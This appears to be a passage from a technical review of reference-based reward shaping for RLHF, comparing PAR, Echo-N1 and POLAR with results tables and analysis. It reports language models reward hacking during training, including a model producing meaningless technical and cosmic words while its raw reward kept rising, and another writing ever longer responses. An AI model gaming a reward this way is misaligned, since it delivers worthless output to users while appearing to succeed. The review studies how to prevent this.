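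The team trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts, using ten reference responses per prompt. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The team then compared PAR with seven other remedies and with the raw reward. The win rate in the table is the share of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons that each trained model won against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 and corrected for response length.

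| Method | What it changes | Win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | nothing | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| ℓ2 | penalizes squared scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 |
| ODIN | trains separate outputs for quality and length | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Clip | limits rewards to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Meanstd | subtracts the running mean, divides by the standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
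| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Minmax | rescales rewards to run from their running minimum to maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The raw reward kept rising during training while response quality collapsed. In one case, the model answered a request for presentation slides about chips in aerospace with a string of technical and cosmic words that had almost no meaning.

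The table compares the methods after one full pass of training, but PPO on the raw reward produced better models earlier in the run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model a run produces. Its main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Over a second pass, the win rates of Minmax and WARM declined while PAR's stayed high.

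PAR did as well with one reference response as with ten. A single reference might be unusually good or bad, but this matters little near the middle of the sigmoid, where the choice of reference hardly changes the gap between two responses' rewards. For example, responses A1 and A2 get rewards of 0.73 and 0.5 if the reference is A2, and 0.5 and 0.27 if it is A1, so the gap is 0.23 either way. An uncentered sigmoid, σ(r), did substantially worse than PAR with one reference.

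### Why a reference helps

Subtraction alone doesn't change the optimal language model, so the improvement must come from the bounded curve or from how training proceeds. PAR's curve does change the optimal model in principle. At β = 1, that model would write A1 56% of the time, compared with 73% under the raw reward. But Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005, and with such a weak divergence penalty PAR hardly changes the optimal model's choices among typical responses. A reward gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds by e^46, so the model would always write A1, as it would with the raw reward.

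PAR reduces the incentive to move far above the reference. Without shaping, each extra point of raw reward counts in full. Under PAR, it adds about a quarter of a point near the reference and less than a hundredth when the response is already five points above. The reward model is also least reliable at high scores. The team found that its predicted chance of beating the reference matched the judge's verdicts up to about 80%, but no longer tracked them well above that. PAR limits the incentive only weakly at that point, since the slope of its curve at 80% is still about two-thirds of its maximum.

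Other experiments support limiting the reward. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the final reward and raised the win rate, and capping rewards at a value such as 5 did the same. However, the effect of a fixed cap depends on prompt offsets. Under reward model 2, a cap of 5 would give B1 and B2 the same reward but leave the gap between A1 and A2 unchanged.

Minmax is the most informative comparison because it uses no reference. It reached 67.0%, close to PAR's 70.8%, so most of the improvement over the raw reward doesn't require a reference. Apart from updates to the running minimum and maximum, Minmax only shifts and rescales rewards. If rewards range over 20 points, dividing by 20 has the same effect as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1, which is a sensible remedy for reward hacking with or without an anchor.

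Meanstd also rescales rewards but failed, possibly because it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the range that Minmax divides by. The range of 33,000 normally distributed rewards is about eight standard deviations, so Meanstd would leave rewards about eight times larger than Minmax does. Clip failed too, perhaps because its limits rise with the running mean and so never stop the rewards from growing. Fu and colleagues didn't run each method at several values of β, which would show how much the results in the table depend on the scale of the rewards.

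The log-sigmoid's lower score is harder to explain by how its curve levels off, because three points above the reference its slope is almost the same as PAR's (0.047 and 0.045). The two differ mainly below the reference, where the log-sigmoid keeps a slope near 1 and has no lower limit. Its reference is also higher, at the 85th percentile, so the slope stays steep for longer during training. Using a typical response as the reference might have closed part of the gap in scores.

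Fu and colleagues explain PAR's benefit by its effect on the critic, which learns by squared error. Very large or variable rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and bad predictions lead to bad updates of the language model. Their training curves show a much smaller and steadier critic loss with PAR. Their theorem supports this explanation less than it appears to, because it bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their discount factor γ of 0.999. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound, because the shaped reward arrives once, at the end of the response, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1/4.

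To test the critic explanation, the team compared PAR with the raw reward on HH-RLHF, using four base models and several training algorithms. PPO and its simpler relative A2C train a critic, while GRPO doesn't. With Gemma2-2B under A2C, the raw reward's win rate fell to 40% while PAR's stayed near 74%. Under GRPO, both were stable on that model. These results fit the critic explanation, but others don't. Llama 3.1 8B didn't collapse under A2C, despite the critic. Under GRPO, its win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw reward, even without a critic, and ended at 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base under GRPO, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

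GRPO may also gain less from PAR because it already makes some of the same corrections. It compares responses to the same prompt, which cancels the prompt offset, and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation, which removes the unit. The division also partly undoes the sigmoid's leveling off. If all the responses score between 0.98 and 0.99, for example, it rescales those small differences to a standard deviation of 1.

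Two authors checked the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, by labeling 200 comparisons themselves. One preferred the PAR-trained model 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with the judge on about 75% of individual comparisons. The check covered only one base model trained with PAR, so it doesn't directly confirm the gap between PAR and other methods.

### Echo-N1: references for emotional conversation

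In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues at NatureSelect (2025) applied references to a task without verifiable answers, training a 32-billion-parameter model to be an emotionally supportive companion. One experiment used WorldPM-72B, a reward model they had fine-tuned on their own preference data. When its raw score was the reward, the language model began reward hacking after about 3,000 training samples, writing ever longer responses. When the reward was instead the predicted probability of beating a fixed, highly rated answer, hacking began after about 4,000 samples.

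This only delays the problem. The version with a reference also turned an unbounded score into a probability between 0 and 1, so we can't separate the effect of the reference from the effect of bounding the score. The result comes from comparing training curves, and the team reports no repeated runs.

Hacking began later still when the reward was 1 for beating the reference and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on which score is higher, so the prompt offset and the unit don't affect it. However, GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. If a language model beats the reference 95% of the time, 77% of groups of five will contain only 1s. At 50%, all five rewards are the same in only 6% of groups.

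The final system therefore needed references of suitable difficulty. The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at several levels of quality and used those graded 3 out of 5 as references. It also discarded prompts where the language model already beat the reference consistently. A separate model, trained to reason in writing before comparing two responses, judged whether each new response was better than the reference.

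The grade matters for anchoring as well as difficulty. If the references for all prompts deserve the same grade, "better than the reference" means the same thing for every prompt. The information about absolute quality comes from Gemini's grading, so an error in a grade shifts the standard for that prompt.

### POLAR: a reward model that always reads a reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model that reads the prompt, the reference and the candidate response together and outputs one score, rather than subtracting one separately calculated score from another.

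They first trained it without human labels. For each text prefix, one language model from a large pool wrote two continuations and another wrote one. The reward model learned to give a higher score when the candidate and the reference came from the same language model, using the loss

−log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) ),

where A₁ is the reference, A₂ comes from the same model as A₁, and B₁ comes from the other model. The pool contained 184 models and training checkpoints, and the data for the 7-billion-parameter version came to 3.6 trillion tokens. The team then fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst.

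Both losses compare two scores that share a prompt and a reference. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the losses unchanged, even if that number varies with the prompt and reference. If the second-best response scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then 11 and 10 would fit equally well. Scoring against a reference therefore does not by itself give POLAR's scores a fixed zero. A developer could create one by convention, by scoring the reference against itself and subtracting that score from the others.

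POLAR rewards closeness to a reference response that people consider good, so a candidate that is better than the reference may not score higher. The quality of the reference then limits what training can reach, whereas PAR keeps rewarding improvement beyond the reference, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

To measure how much references help, Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3-8B, an open language model, with PPO and several versions of the reward model. They scored the language model by its average over 20 benchmarks, which was 56.5 before this training.

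| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reference, no pretraining | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Reference, no pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and pretraining (POLAR) | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The reference added 1 to 2 points and the pretraining another 2 to 3. References also add information that comparisons alone don't supply at training time, such as a correct solution to a math problem. But fine-tuning the language model directly on the reference responses gave 56.4, no better than before training.

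On a test of human preferences, POLAR beat the best other reward models by more than 20 percentage points on science and mathematics questions. POLAR was given the response people ranked highest as a reference and had to pick the better of the next two. The team tried the other models with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result, but the comparison still favored POLAR because those models had not been trained to use a reference.

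### Choosing references and paying for them

How scores can be interpreted across prompts depends on the choice of reference. In the table, only the reference changes, while the comparisons stay the same and one rating point equals one logit.

| Response | Deserved rating | Reference is the second response | Reference deserves a 3 | Reference deserves a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
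| A2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| B1 | 1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The last two columns order all four responses correctly because their references are equally good for both prompts. A canned refusal might be a reference of nearly constant quality, since it is useless as an answer to almost any ordinary question. The gap between a response's score and the refusal's would then measure helpfulness on nearly the same scale for every prompt. Wang and colleagues use refusals in a similar way for harmlessness, because "I can't answer that" is about equally harmless whatever the question. A refusal doesn't work as a reference for helpfulness on dangerous requests, where refusing may be the best response.

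A very poor reference also makes measurement and training harder. Nearly every annotator would prefer a good response to it, and such one-sided comparisons are a poor measure of how much better the response is. Under PAR, with a reference that deserves a 0, A1 and A2 would get rewards of 0.98 and 0.95, so training would only weakly favor A1. Wang and colleagues recommend using a good response that the model can realistically match. If the reference is far too good, PAR's rewards bunch together near 0 instead, because the sigmoid is equally flat far below the reference.

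Sampling references from the starting model is the easiest option. It takes one extra response per prompt for PAR, five for contrastive rewards and 64 for the log-sigmoid's percentile, and the developer can generate them all before training. But their quality varies with the prompt's difficulty, so a positive score means only that a response is better than what the starting model usually produces for that prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest replacing the references with the trained model's responses before a second round. This would restore a useful contrast, but it would also change what a score of zero means, so scores from the two rounds wouldn't be comparable.

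References written by people or stronger models cost more, which Dou and colleagues list as a limitation of POLAR. They report using 150,000 labeled examples, while two other reward models, WorldPM and Skywork-Reward-8B, used about 15 million and 40 million. However, their appendix says Skywork-Reward-8B was trained on 80,000 pairs. POLAR's pretraining also took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours.

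In early trials, Dou and colleagues found that a reference from another prompt with a similar reasoning structure could work, which would let one reference serve many prompts. With ordinary reward scores, using a reference from another prompt would bring the prompt offsets back. Using B2 as the reference for A1 gives A1 a score of 4 under the deserved ratings and −6 under reward model 2, and same-prompt comparisons can't show which score is right.
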